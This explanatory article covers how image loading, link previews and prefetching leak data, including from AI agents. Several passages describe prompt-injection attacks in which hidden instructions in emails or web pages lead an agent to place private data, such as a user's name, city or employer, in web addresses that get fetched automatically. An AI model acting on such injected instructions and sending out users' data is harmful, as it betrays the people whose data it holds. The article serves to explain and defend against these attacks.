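# How Image Loading, Link Previews and Prefetching Can Leak Data from AI Agents

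## How can displaying a message send data to a third party?

Email programs, messaging apps and web browsers fetch material from the internet without waiting for a click. An email program may load a remote image, a picture stored on another server, as soon as the reader opens the message. A messaging app visits a linked page to build a link preview, the small card showing the page's title, text and picture. Browsers also prefetch, which means they load a page or look up its server before the user asks for it. Each of these features sends an outbound request, a message to a server on the internet that always includes the address of what the program wants.

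That address can hold private data. The risk has grown with AI agents, programs built on a large language model that read a user's emails, files or web pages and act on them with tools. The text an agent writes may contain addresses, and the software that displays the text may fetch them immediately. If someone has tricked the agent into putting private data in an address, the request sends that data to whoever runs the server. Security engineers call this unauthorised transfer of data exfiltration. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting such a leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw. Microsoft blocked most image loading there in May 2023, and OpenAI added its first protections that December.

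### What an address contains and who keeps it

The address `https://example.com/car_search/London` has three parts. `https` names the protocol, the set of rules for the exchange. The domain, `example.com`, determines which server gets the request. The path is `/car_search/London`. Some addresses also have a question mark followed by a query, a list of named values, so the same service could have used `?city=London` instead. MDN's *What is a URL?*, a guide for web developers, compares a URL to a postal address, where the domain is the city, the path is the building and the query is the apartment number. An address can also end in a # sign and an anchor, which marks a spot on the page. Browsers send the path and the query to the server, but never the anchor.

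In the early web, a path pointed to a real file on the server's disk. MDN notes that a path is now mostly an abstraction and that every server has its own rules for the query. The domain's owner therefore decides what the text after the domain means and can accept any text there. No page has to exist at the address, because the server receives the address before it looks for a page.

Servers also record the requests they receive. Apache's *Log Files*, the manual page on logging for a common web server program, shows a typical setup that writes one line to a file for each request. The line holds the requesting machine's IP address (its network address), the time, the path and query, a code for success or failure, and the size of the reply. Another common format adds the page that led to the request and the browser's identifying information. The manual's sample line records a request for an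 image. The server also logs requests that fail. Anyone who runs a server can therefore use its ordinary log to read the web addresses that other people's software has requested from it.

Encryption does not prevent this. HTTPS encrypts the whole request in transit, including the address, but the receiving server has to decrypt it and often logs the result, as Miessler (2015) pointed out in *Never Send Sensitive Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS*. Developers have long been advised to keep sensitive data out of addresses for this reason. *9.3 Sensitive data does not get sent in the URL*, a rule from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards, lists the browser history, the server's logs and the logs of machines in between as places where the data would end up. InfoQ (2026) describes a new standard request type, QUERY, which lets a search carry its terms in the body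 of the message instead of the address. None of these measures stops an attacker who wants the data in the address.

### Why loading an image resembles a click

When a user clicks a link, the browser sends a request over HTTP, the protocol for fetching pages. When a page contains an image, the browser sends a similar request without a click. According to MDN's *Overview of HTTP*, the browser requests the page, reads the returned file, and then sends further requests for whatever the page embeds, usually images and videos. The server receives the requested address in either case, though other details of the request may hint at whether a person clicked.

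An automatic fetch is an outbound request that software makes when content appears on the screen or arrives in an inbox. A careful reader can inspect a link before deciding to click it, but an automatic fetch happens without that decision. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives image loading and link previews as examples of requests that can run in the background, where the user may never notice them.

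### The car-search link

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives a harmless example of an address that carries personal information. A user asks where to find cars for sale nearby. ChatGPT has the user's home city, London, and answers with a link to the address above, which ends in `/car_search/London`.

The car service learns nothing while the answer is only on the screen. The city is in the conversation, which the user and OpenAI already share, and the link is just text. When the user clicks the link, the browser sends the request, and the service learns that the visitor lives in London, along with their IP address and the time. Most people would accept this because it gets the user the cars in London they wanted.

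Suppose instead that the chat app fetched the same address automatically to draw a preview under the link. The service would then receive the word "London" when the answer appeared, whether or not the user had any interest in the site. If the app company's server fetched the preview, the service's log would show that server's IP address instead of the user's. Apache warns more generally that when a proxy (a go-between server) passes on a request, the log records the proxy. The service would still receive the city, because it is part of the link's address.

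### Three questions to ask of any leak

The variations on the car-search link suggest three questions for every later case: who composed the address, who fetches it, and what triggers the fetch.

The author of the address determines what data can be in it. The fetching party, which is the machine that makes the request, determines whose IP address appears in the server's log. This machine may be the reader's device, the app company's server or the agent's own tool. For instance, OpenAI tells website owners that ChatGPT uses a program named ChatGPT-User to visit pages for users, and publishes the program's IP addresses. The trigger for the request determines whether the victim has any chance to prevent the leak. An attack is zero-click if it needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the product. The security company PromptArmor makes this distinction for agents that people talk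 to through messaging apps. It says a malicious link in the agent's message can leak data without a click if link previews are on, whereas the user would typically have to click the link if previews are off.

| Case | Who composed the address | Who fetches it | What triggers the fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking pixel in a newsletter | The sender, before sending | The reader's device or the email company's server | Opening the message |
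| Car-search link in an AI answer | The agent, after learning the user's city | The reader's device | A click |
| Remote image in an AI answer | The agent | Usually the reader's device | Display of the answer |
| Link in a message that an agent posts | The agent | Often the app company's server | Arrival of the message |
| Page that an agent opens during a task | The agent, or the author of something it read | The agent's own tool | A step in the task |

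The table's first row shows the oldest case, the tracking pixel. This is a remote image, usually invisible, that a sender includes in a message to detect when someone opens it. The sender sets the image's address before sending the message. The address may contain a code for the recipient, but the sender already knows that code. The sender learns only that the image was requested, when, and from which IP address.

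An agent composes a web address after reading the user's material, so the address can reveal information to the server's owner, such as a city, a document title or a line from an email. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) described how this could happen in workplace chat. After a successful attack, a chatbot with access to private data could post a link whose address contained some of that data, and the app's preview feature would then send it to the server. The feature would be working as designed, since it was built for links that people paste.

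### How a stranger gets to write the address

An agent that took instructions only from its user would have little reason to compose such an address, but prompt injection can give it one. In prompt injection, an AI system reads material that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. The term dates from September 2022, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discussed examples by Riley Goodside. Goodside had given GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, a text to translate that contained an order to do something else.

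The attacker does not need access to the victim's account. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. SQL injection, an older attack, also hides commands in text that reaches a database. Developers can reliably prevent it by marking the text as data, which the database will then never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. They process the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predict what comes next. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix this.

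Training has made the attacks harder. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, they had to make an agent do something harmful while its final answer showed the user no sign of it. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are a poor guide to the odds for any one email today, because the participants were trying hard and the models were those current at the time. Still, every model failed sometimes, and an attacker can send the same message to many people at almost no cost. Attacks have also been found outside the competition. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security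 firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

The more effective attacks now look like ordinary correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It posed as a follow-up to a staff meeting and told the assistant to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to a site the email named. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. The agent's own tool would have made the request. To counter such attacks, OpenAI checks whether an outgoing web address contains information from the conversation, and if it does, blocks the request or asks the user first. A case much closer to the car-search link involved Claude, Anthropic's assistant. According to Willison (2026),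 researchers extracted a user's name, home city and employer through links that Claude's web-fetching tool followed. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it stopped the tool from following links inside the pages it fetched.

### The conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traced these incidents to a combination of three conditions. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (anything an attacker could have written), and a way to communicate externally. One tool can meet more than one condition. For example, a mailbox holds private data, and any stranger can write to it. Willison lists 14 cases in named products between April 2023 and February 2025, from ChatGPT and Google Bard to Slack and Grok. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which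 data could leave.

Developers can close an outbound channel only if they know it exists, and automatic fetches make one easy to miss. If the window that shows an agent's answers loads remote images, the agent can cause an outbound request just by writing. A developer who gave the agent no tool for sending anything may therefore wrongly conclude that it can't send data out. The same goes for any other agent interface, meaning any place where text written by an AI agent appears, whether on a screen, in a posted message or in a saved file.

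OpenAI's engineers approach the problem through source and sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. In OpenAI's usage, a source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attack needs both. Willison's untrusted content is a source, his way out is a sink, and the private data is what the attacker wants to extract. OpenAI's stated goal is that sensitive information should never leave silently or without a safeguard. Image loads and previews make this difficult because they are designed to run without notifying the user, so OpenAI's rule is to fetch automatically only addresses already known to be public.

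The underlying mistake is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had used one party's permission to carry out another party's request, and it had no way to keep the two apart. Hardy proposed attaching permission to each request, so that the compiler could write a user's output only where that user had a right to write.

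An agent that reads a stranger's email is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because the user lets it open the mailbox and the stranger suggests what to do with the contents. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because remedies like Hardy's depend on a separation that the models lack, and recommends surrounding the model with ordinary code that limits what it can do when an attack succeeds. The window that displays the answer is part of that code, and it can fail the way the compiler did. It loads an image because the text contains an address, without tracking whether the address came from the user, the agent or the stranger.

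## What did email programs do about tracking pixels and remote images?

Email programs had to handle web addresses from strangers long before AI agents did, because any sender can put a remote image in a message. Some programs blocked these images until the reader asked for them. Google later began to fetch them through its own servers, and Apple began to fetch them before anyone opened the message. These measures hide much about the reader, but whoever runs the image's server still receives the full address. That matters little when the sender wrote the whole address. In 2018, however, researchers used remote images to extract the text of encrypted emails.

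### How a tracking pixel works

A tracking pixel's address generally contains values specific to the recipient, according to the *Recommendation on tracking pixels in emails* (2026) from CNIL, the French data protection regulator. For example, a shop could end the address with a different number in each subscriber's copy of its newsletter. If the server receives a request for the address ending in 4217 at 7:42 on Tuesday morning, the shop learns that subscriber 4217 opened the newsletter then.

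The request can also reveal the recipient's device, operating system and IP address, according to *Robust identification of email tracking* (2018). An IP address gives a rough location. Repeated requests show how often someone returns to a message, and Apple warns in *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* that senders may also learn whether the recipient forwarded it. Xu, Hao and colleagues point out in *Privacy Risk Assessment on Email Tracking* that someone could use these records for covert surveillance. Spammers use the same method to learn which email addresses are active.

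Website trackers often start with an anonymous visitor, but an email sender already knows the recipient's address, which is almost unique to one person and easy to match with their accounts elsewhere.

### How common the practice is

In *I never signed up for this!*, Englehardt, Han and Narayanan (2018) measured email tracking by signing up for newsletters with an automated browser. The browser visited 15,700 websites and filled in the sign-up forms it found, which produced 12,618 emails from 902 senders. The researchers then opened each email twice in a simulated webmail program that loaded images but ran no scripts, and recorded the outbound requests.

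In one study, 85% of the emails loaded something from a third party (a company other than the sender), and 70% contained material that public blocklists class as trackers. Half of the emails with third-party content contacted no more than two such companies, but a few contacted about 50.

In 29% of the emails, a request also passed the recipient's email address to a third party, either in plain text or as a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for a given address. The researchers judged 62% of these leaks to be intentional. Hashing gave little protection, because a company that already has a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for matches.

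Loading a single image can send data to several companies, as happened with a pixel in a *Washington Examiner* newsletter. The email program first requested the pixel from the newspaper's server, using a web address that contained the reader's email address. That server redirected the program to LiveIntent, the tracking company that received email addresses from the most senders in the study. The program then followed redirects through several other companies.

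The study covered newsletters, so its percentages don't describe a typical mailbox. The simulated email program was also permissive, and one that blocked images would have leaked less. The researchers calculated that two widely used blocklists would have cut the number of third parties receiving email addresses from 99 to 51.

For its more recent *Spam Watch* (2025), the email provider Proton subscribed a test inbox to 50 large US retailers and recorded their emails from 4 November to 1 December 2025. It found that 80% of the retailers put trackers in every marketing email. Victoria's Secret averaged almost 14 per message, while five retailers, including H&M and New Balance, used none. Proton has an interest in the result because its email service blocks trackers, and it relied on its own detection tools. The 80% is also a share of retailers, whereas the 2018 study counted emails, so the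 two figures can't be compared to tell whether tracking has grown. Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, similarly found that email marketing platforms use pixels in virtually all cases, according to A&O Shearman's *Tracking pixels in emails*.

### Blocking images until the reader asks

The simplest defence is for the email program not to request remote images, so the sender learns nothing from the pixel. If the reader then chooses to load the images, the reader's own device requests them and the sender gets the information the pixel normally reveals.

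Gmail worked this way for years because, Google said, an unknown sender might use an image to attack the reader's computer. Messages arrived without their pictures, and readers had to press a "display images below" link to see them. The link loaded every image in the message, so anyone who wanted to see a product photo loaded the tracking pixel as well. Gmail relaxed the rule in stages. Google (2009), a post on the Gmail blog, explained how users could stop Gmail from showing images automatically, either for one sender or for everyone.

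Englehardt and colleagues tested 16 email programs in 2017 and found that only five blocked remote images in ordinary mail by default. Four others, including three versions of Gmail, fetched images through a proxy. With the remaining seven, the reader's device requested images directly when they opened the message, although six of those programs blocked images in suspected spam.

### Gmail's image proxy

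In December 2013, *Images Now Showing* (Rae-Grant, 2013) announced that Gmail would display all images automatically instead of asking readers first, because Google would now fetch them through its own servers. Such a server, called an image proxy, requests remote images on the reader's behalf, so the sender does not see the reader's device. Google would also check the images for known viruses. Users could still choose to be asked, and those who had already chosen this kept their setting.

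Valsorda (2013), in *How the new Gmail image proxy works*, tested the proxy on the day of the announcement. He emailed himself a message containing an image hosted on his own server. The server logged no request when the message reached his phone or when he looked at his inbox on a computer. When he opened the message, a request arrived immediately from a Google machine, with a false browser name. Loading the image again produced another request.

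The proxy therefore hid his IP address and browser, and it kept the sender from using cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. The sender could still tell that he had opened the message, and when. Valsorda concluded that Gmail's default had become worse for privacy, because images that used to load only after a click now loaded automatically. He noted that users who turned automatic loading off would still benefit from the proxy when they chose to view an image.

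After Gmail began caching images, MarTech reported in *How Gmail Improved Security & Email Analytics by Caching Images* that everyone who opened an email in Gmail seemed to marketers to be using Firefox in Mountain View, California, where Google has its image servers. Gmail's website also went from 2% of all recorded openings to nearly 20%. Senders knew less about where Gmail users were, but they probably detected many more of them opening messages.

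The proxy also didn't protect data in the image's address, because Google's server has to request the address the sender wrote to get the right image. Englehardt and colleagues pointed out that a proxy therefore can't stop an email from passing the recipient's email address to a third party. They added that a proxy makes blocking on the reader's side harder. It replaces each image's address with one on the email provider's server, so blocking software can no longer easily tell a tracker from an ordinary picture. Proxying the images in an AI assistant's answer likewise doesn't stop data in their addresses from leaking, and those addresses may contain far more than an email address.

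### Apple's Mail Privacy Protection

Apple went further and tried to hide whether the user had opened a message. It announced Mail Privacy Protection in June 2021, and *Apple Putting a Stop to Email Tracking Pixels With Mail Privacy Protection* (MacRumors, 2021) reproduced the company's explanation. When a message arrives, the Mail app downloads its remote images in the background, whether or not the user opens the message. The sender's server still receives a request, but the request no longer shows that anyone has read the message.

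The download passes through two relays, which are intermediary servers run by different organisations. Of the two, only the first organisation can see the user's IP address and only the second can see what the user is downloading. The second relay identifies the user to the sender's server only in general terms, so no single organisation can connect the user with the images in their mail. The sender can still infer that the message reached a working mailbox, because the relay requests the pixel's full web address, including any code that identifies the recipient.

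Users lose little with this protection. Mail sometimes can't load images privately, for example when the device uses a virtual private network. According to Apple's *If you see 'Unable to load remote content privately'*, the app then shows a notice and waits for the user to tap a button. People who want no requests at all have to turn off Protect Mail Activity, the setting that downloads images in the background, before they can block remote images. Apple lists the two as alternatives in its settings guide for the Mac.

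One user's tests suggest the background download doesn't always happen. *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work* describes Cardwell's tests of the feature on two iPhones. Mail fetched the images only when he opened a message, even if he waited for hours. Apple's relays hid his IP address, but the sender could still learn when he opened the message. Cardwell reported this in early 2025, and Apple replied that the feature was working as expected. He suspects his type of mail account may be the cause, so other users may not have the problem.

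### Defaults today

Some of the most popular email programs still load images automatically. The table shows each program's default for ordinary mail. The last two rows come from the 2017 tests, and those programs may have changed since.

| Program | What happens to remote images by default | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Gmail shows them through Google's proxy, but asks first if a message looks suspicious | Google's *Turn images on or off in Gmail* |
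| Apple Mail | Mail asks new users whether they want Mail Privacy Protection | 9to5Mac |
| Proton Mail | Proton blocks tracking pixels | Proton |
| Outlook 2016, Outlook Web App, Yahoo Mail on the web, Thunderbird | The program blocked them until the reader asked | Englehardt and colleagues |
| Outlook.com, Windows Mail | The reader's device fetched them, except in suspected spam | Englehardt and colleagues |

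Google's help page still warns that senders may sometimes know whether a user has opened an email with an image.

### New rules for senders

Regulators have recently put pressure on senders. European data protection authorities consider tracking pixels subject to the same law as cookies, because a pixel makes the reader's device send out information. In April 2026, France's CNIL explained how this applies to email. A company needs the recipient's consent to use pixels to measure a campaign, build a profile or detect fraud. It does not need consent when a pixel helps secure a login, or when it only wants to stop writing to people who never open its messages. For that second purpose, it should in principle keep only the date, not the time, of the last opening.

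CNIL gave companies that already held people's email addresses three months to tell those people about the pixels and let them object. That period ended on 14 July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *France email tracking pixels* (2026). The deadline led many companies to send people in France almost identical notices at once, as Raby (2026) reported in *Canal+, France.tv, L'Équipe… pourquoi tant de sites vous envoient un email*. In *Pixels de suivi dans les courriels*, CNIL asked senders and their suppliers in November how compliance was going.

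Italy adopted similar rules the same month as France. They generally require prior consent, with some exemptions, according to Inside Privacy's *Italian DPA publishes guidelines on email tracking pixels*. Companies had until 29 October 2026 to comply, according to iubenda's *Garante email tracking pixel rules* (2026).

Companies may ask for consent through a link in an email, but some email programs load links in advance, which could record consent that the user never gave. CNIL therefore recommends that the link lead to a page where the person has to press a button to consent.

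These rules apply to companies that send email. CNIL does not hold email providers responsible for pixels, though it notes that providers can block them. The rules will do little to stop an attacker who is already breaking the law, so protection from attackers still depends on the email program.

### EFAIL

An ordinary tracking pixel can't reveal what a message says, because the sender chooses the pixel's address before sending it. In May 2018 Damian Poddebniak, Christian Dresen, Jens Müller and colleagues published EFAIL, a set of attacks that made the recipient's email program add text from emails encrypted with S/MIME or OpenPGP to the address. These standards are meant to keep a message secret even from someone who has broken into the mail account. Companies mainly use S/MIME, while journalists, activists and whistleblowers often rely on OpenPGP.

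The attacker needed a copy of an encrypted email, perhaps from a hacked account or an old backup. They could not read it, but they could alter it and send it to someone who had the key. That person's email program decrypted the message and loaded a remote image whose address contained the decrypted text. The request for the image delivered the text to the attacker's server. The attack was zero-click, since the victim only had to open an email in a program that loaded remote content.

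EFAIL is the closest precedent for leaks from AI agents. In both cases, the attacker chooses the server, and software with access to the victim's private data adds that data to the URL it requests. Hiding the reader's IP address would not have stopped EFAIL, because the attacker wanted the decrypted text of the email.

The researchers exploited weaknesses in both the email programs and the encryption standards. Apple Mail, its iPhone version and Thunderbird put the attacker's text and the decrypted text into a single page without isolating them from each other. The standards did not reliably prevent a program from displaying a message that someone had altered. OpenPGP included a check for alterations, but several programs still displayed a message that failed the check, with only a warning. The researchers found ways to extract text from 25 of the 35 S/MIME programs they tested and 10 of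 the 28 OpenPGP programs. With S/MIME, one malicious email could expose up to 500 encrypted messages. The equivalent attack on OpenPGP worked only about one time in three.

The researchers began notifying developers in November 2017, about six months before they published. *Email encryption standards hacked* (2018), a news report from the day of publication, stated that the developers had fixed the gaps. On their EFAIL website, the researchers were more cautious, describing the fixes as specific patches that might not stop new variants. Others later found ways round them in Thunderbird and Apple Mail. The researchers thought it safest to decrypt messages in a separate application, so that the decrypted text would not be in a program that loads images. They also suggested turning off HTML, the web page format that lets an email include remote images and styling.

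The longer-term remedy was to change the standards. A draft of the new S/MIME standard recommended encryption that detects alterations and warned developers to treat the parts of a message as if they came from different sources. The OpenPGP draft dropped support for messages without a check for alterations and said that programs should not show altered text at all.

Email programs have still not fully solved the problem. *Styled to Steal* (2025) found that widely used programs did not adequately separate an attacker's content from the decrypted message, and that an attacker could extract the text of encrypted emails using only styling instructions.

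## How do link previews in messaging apps expose data, and what did the apps change?

Before a messaging app can show a link preview, the sender's device, the recipient's device or a server run by the app's company must visit the linked page. Which one visits determines who learns what. After two researchers compared popular apps in 2020, Reddit and LINE stopped exposing their users' IP addresses, while Facebook and Twitter replied that their previews were working as intended. In every design, the linked site receives the link's full address.

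### How an app makes a preview

Suppose someone pastes `https://example.com/car_search/London` into a chat. The app recognises the web address, and the fetching party requests the page. It then looks for a summary in the page's head, the part of the code that holds information about the page. For the car service, the summary might look like this:

```html
<meta property="og:title" content="Used cars in London"/>
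<meta property="og:description" content="Cars for sale near you"/>
<meta property="og:image" content="https://example.com/car.jpg"/>
<meta property="og:url" content="https://example.com/car_search/London"/>
```

These lines are Open Graph tags, a format that came from Facebook. Twitter has a similar format called Twitter Cards. The device or server that fetches the page copies the title and description, then sends another request for the picture. The app combines the text and picture into a card and attaches it to the message. In *Link Previews*, a guide for website owners, WhatsApp asks them to put the tags in the first 300 KB of the page and to keep the picture under 600 KB.

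The last tag should contain the page's address without codes that identify a user. This doesn't protect privacy during the preview, because whatever fetches the page can read the tag only after requesting the address the person pasted. By then, any code in that address has already reached the site.

Website owners write the tags that control what the card shows, so a preview doesn't reliably show what a reader will find after clicking. Stivala and Pellegrino (2020), in *Deceptive Previews*, tested 20 social networks and messaging apps and produced harmless-looking previews for malicious pages on all of them. An attacker only had to change the page's content on Facebook, Xing, Plurk and Slack, but also had to register a suitable domain for the other 16. WhatsApp identifies itself in its preview requests, and in its guide it invites website owners to tailor the page accordingly.

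The request may also happen before the message is sent. WhatsApp fetches the page while the sender is still composing the message. Telegram introduced previews in April 2015, and its *Link Previews* (2015) explained that the app starts analysing a link as soon as someone pastes it. In both apps, a person who pastes the wrong link and deletes it before sending may already have caused a request.

### Who makes the request

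The table compares the designs. A year in the table is when the app was tested or reported on, and the app may have changed since.

| Fetching party | What the linked site learns besides the address | Who else learns about the link | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's device | The sender's IP address, unless the app hides it | Only the recipient | WhatsApp, Signal, Wire; iMessage and Viber (2020) |
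| Recipient's device | The recipient's IP address and roughly when the message appeared | Nobody | Jami, according to a user; Reddit's chat (until 2020) |
| Company's server | The server's IP address | The company, which may also copy the page | Slack, Snapchat; Telegram (2018); Discord, Facebook Messenger, Instagram, LINE, LinkedIn, Twitter and Zoom (2020) |
| No preview | Nothing until someone clicks | Nobody | Threema, TikTok and WeChat (2020) |

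When the sender's device creates the preview, the app visits the page and sends the finished card along with the link. Wire's *Understand link previews* points out that the recipient's app then does not have to contact the website. This protects the recipient from a malicious link, but the site learns the sender's IP address. WhatsApp's request also includes the app's version, whether it runs on Android, an iPhone or the web, and a language setting. The Star's *The price users pay for WhatsApp's handy new link previews* (2026) warns that website operators can use the IP address to track a person's browsing. Status, a smaller messaging app, gives its users a similar warning about IP addresses.

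With previews generated on **the recipient's device**, the app visits the page when a message with a link arrives or appears on the screen. As with a tracking pixel, an attacker can learn someone's IP address by sending them a link, even if they don't click it. This design has mostly disappeared, but in *Link Previews*, a discussion on the forum of the messaging app Jami, a user complained that the app requested every link they received and caused a burst of network traffic whenever they opened a chat. Another user explained how to turn previews off in the desktop version.

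In some apps, **the company's server** fetches the preview. As with Gmail's image proxy, the site sees the company's IP address instead of the user's. This is also the easiest design for an app that runs in a browser, because browsers normally stop one site's scripts from reading pages on another site. Stivala and Pellegrino give this as the reason most of the platforms they studied use servers. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, runs such a service and keeps each response for 30 minutes to avoid repeated requests. Slack also fetches pictures through a proxy. It says this hides the referrer, which shows where a request came from and could include the name of a team or project.

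The drawback is that the company learns about the link, which conflicts with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient should be able to read a message. NVD's *CVE-2018-20436*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes this problem in Telegram. The company's servers requested addresses that a user had typed into a "secret chat", even before the user sent the message. The entry is disputed. A third party attributed the behaviour to the user's setting for link previews in secret chats, which would make it a risky option rather than a programming error.

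Signal tried to avoid both drawbacks when it introduced previews in 2019. *I link therefore I am* (jlund, 2019), a post on Signal's blog, explains that the sender's app fetches the page through a proxy. The site receives the proxy's IP address, and encryption between the app and the site hides the page's full address from Signal. The app also downloads pictures in overlapping blocks of a fixed size, which makes a picture's size harder to infer at the proxy.

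Signal first supported previews only for Imgur, Instagram, Reddit and YouTube. It now makes them for any site whose address starts with `https`, according to Signal's *Can link previews be disabled?*. However, the proxy may not cover all of these sites. Mozilla's *Signal Privacy Review* mentions it in connection with popular websites such as YouTube and Instagram, so it may not protect people who need to hide their IP address from a small site.

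### Mysk and Bakry's study

In October 2020, security researchers Tommy Mysk and Talal Haj Bakry published *Link Previews*, a comparison of popular chat apps on iPhones and Android phones. They sent links to files and pages on their own server and watched which machines requested them and how much each downloaded. The study named 16 apps and withheld the names of two others that had exposed recipients' IP addresses. SecurityWeek's *Link Previews in Chat Apps Pose Privacy, Security Issues* identified one as Reddit, which had already fixed the problem in its chat feature. The other company was still working on a fix.

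LINE offered end-to-end encryption, but when its app found a link in an encrypted message, it sent the link to a LINE server to make the preview, which exposed the link to the company. Making previews on a server can hide users' IP addresses from the linked site, but LINE's server passed on the addresses of both the sender and the recipient. LINE agreed that it should not forward IP addresses and fixed this in new versions of its apps. The company still considered it acceptable to send links to its server, but it added an explanation to its help pages and told users how to turn previews off.

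The researchers also worried about private files. Many storage services let users create a link that anyone who has it can use to open a document. If a user sends such a link through an app that makes previews on the company's servers, those servers can open the document too. In the tests, most servers stopped downloading after a fixed amount, from 15 MB for Discord to 50 MB for Slack and LinkedIn. Even the lowest limit is large enough for most contracts, medical records or photos.

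Facebook Messenger and Instagram, which shared the same servers, had no such limit. Messenger's servers downloaded whole pictures and videos, and Instagram's downloaded files of any type. When the researchers sent a link to a 2.6 GB file in an Instagram message, several Facebook servers began downloading it at once. They downloaded a total of about 24.7 GB from the researchers' server.

Instagram's and LinkedIn's servers also ran scripts from the linked pages, for at least 20 seconds in the tests. On LinkedIn, this let the researchers get past the download limit. Apps that fetched links on the user's phone could also have trouble with large files. Viber, for example, downloaded the whole file to the sender's phone, which could drain the battery and use up a data plan.

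| App | What the researchers found | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | The recipient's device fetched links in chats | Fixed it |
| LINE | Its server received links from encrypted chats and forwarded users' IP addresses | Stopped forwarding IP addresses, kept fetching links on its server |
| Facebook Messenger, Instagram | Servers downloaded very large files | Said this was intended and that it did not store the data |
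| Twitter | Servers downloaded up to 25 MB | Said this was intended |
| Slack | Servers downloaded up to 50 MB | Said it kept previews for about 30 minutes |
| Zoom | Servers downloaded up to 30 MB | Said it was looking into the issue |
| Discord, Google Hangouts, LinkedIn | Servers downloaded up to 15, 20 and 50 MB | Had not replied when the study came out |

The tests could show what a server downloaded, but not what the company kept afterwards, so they could not confirm Slack's statement that it kept the data for 30 minutes or Facebook's statement that it did not store the data. The researchers suggested that private documents might remain on preview servers and become public in a data breach, but they had no evidence that this had happened.

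Facebook later removed previews from Messenger and Instagram chats for users in Europe. Mysk and Bakry reported the change in a February 2021 update and attributed it to European regulations.

### What users and administrators can turn off

WhatsApp users can now turn off link previews under Settings, Privacy, Advanced. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp beta for Android 2.24.8.11* reported during testing that WhatsApp meant the setting to keep other websites from learning users' IP addresses. Mozilla's *WhatsApp Privacy Review* says previews stay on unless the user changes the setting. Signal also has previews on by default, and the user's choice carries over to their linked devices. Wire has a similar setting for the links a user sends.

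Signal and Telegram also let the sender remove a single preview by tapping an X before sending the message, but the app has already fetched the page by the time the preview appears.

Each Slack member can choose not to see text previews or images from linked websites, according to Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences*. Other people in the channel may still see them, so the setting can't be relied on to stop Slack's server from visiting the page. Slack also shows no preview if a message contains more than five links or if someone posted the same link in the conversation within the past hour. These rules reduce clutter but don't guarantee privacy.

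Administrators have broader controls. Slack's *Manage link previews* describes a list of websites whose previews a workspace has blocked. Such a list can block known sites, but an attacker can register a new domain. Webex, Cisco's meeting and messaging product, lets an administrator turn off previews for the whole organisation. Webex's *Preview Shared Links* adds that only people in the sender's organisation can see previews, and only in spaces with up to 2,000 members. Webex also checks each link with Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites, before showing a preview. This helps against known phishing sites, but a server that only records the addresses it receives may look harmless.

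### What bot developers can turn off

Developers who write bots, programs that post messages automatically, can often control previews for each message. Some options clearly stop the request for the linked page, while others may only remove the preview card.

Developers can stop Slack from fetching the links in a message by setting both `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false. According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, the first option covers pages that are mostly text, and the second covers images, video and audio. Slack's server normally has to fetch a link to find out which kind it is, so turning off only one option may remove the preview without preventing the request.

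Slack also lets other companies' apps preview links to up to five domains that they register. When someone posts a matching link, Slack sends the app the address and some details, such as the channel, but not the text of the message. Slack can also send the address earlier, when the person pastes the link into the message box, so the company that made the app may learn about a link that nobody sends.

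Developers can turn off the link preview for a Telegram message with the `is_disabled` option, according to python-telegram-bot's *LinkPreviewOptions*, the manual page for a library used to write Telegram bots. Telegram's own library has the same option. If the developer leaves previews on and doesn't choose a link, Telegram uses the first address in the text. The developer can also specify a different address for Telegram to fetch for the preview.

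Discord calls its preview cards embeds. According to Discord's *Message Resource*, a developer can mark a message with `SUPPRESS_EMBEDS` to leave all embeds out of it. That definition doesn't rule out Discord's server visiting the link. Developers who want to prevent the request as well as the card would need to test this with their own server.

### The person who shares the link

These designs all rest on the assumption that a person chose to share the link. Slack makes this explicit when it explains why it ignores `robots.txt`, a file in which website owners tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Slack used to follow these files, but users complained because so many sites became inaccessible. It decided that it didn't need to follow the rules for crawlers, since its program doesn't follow links from page to page and "we're acting on behalf of a human". WhatsApp similarly describes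 its request as made on the sender's behalf. Mysk and Bakry favoured fetching on the sender's device because someone who sends a link presumably trusts it.

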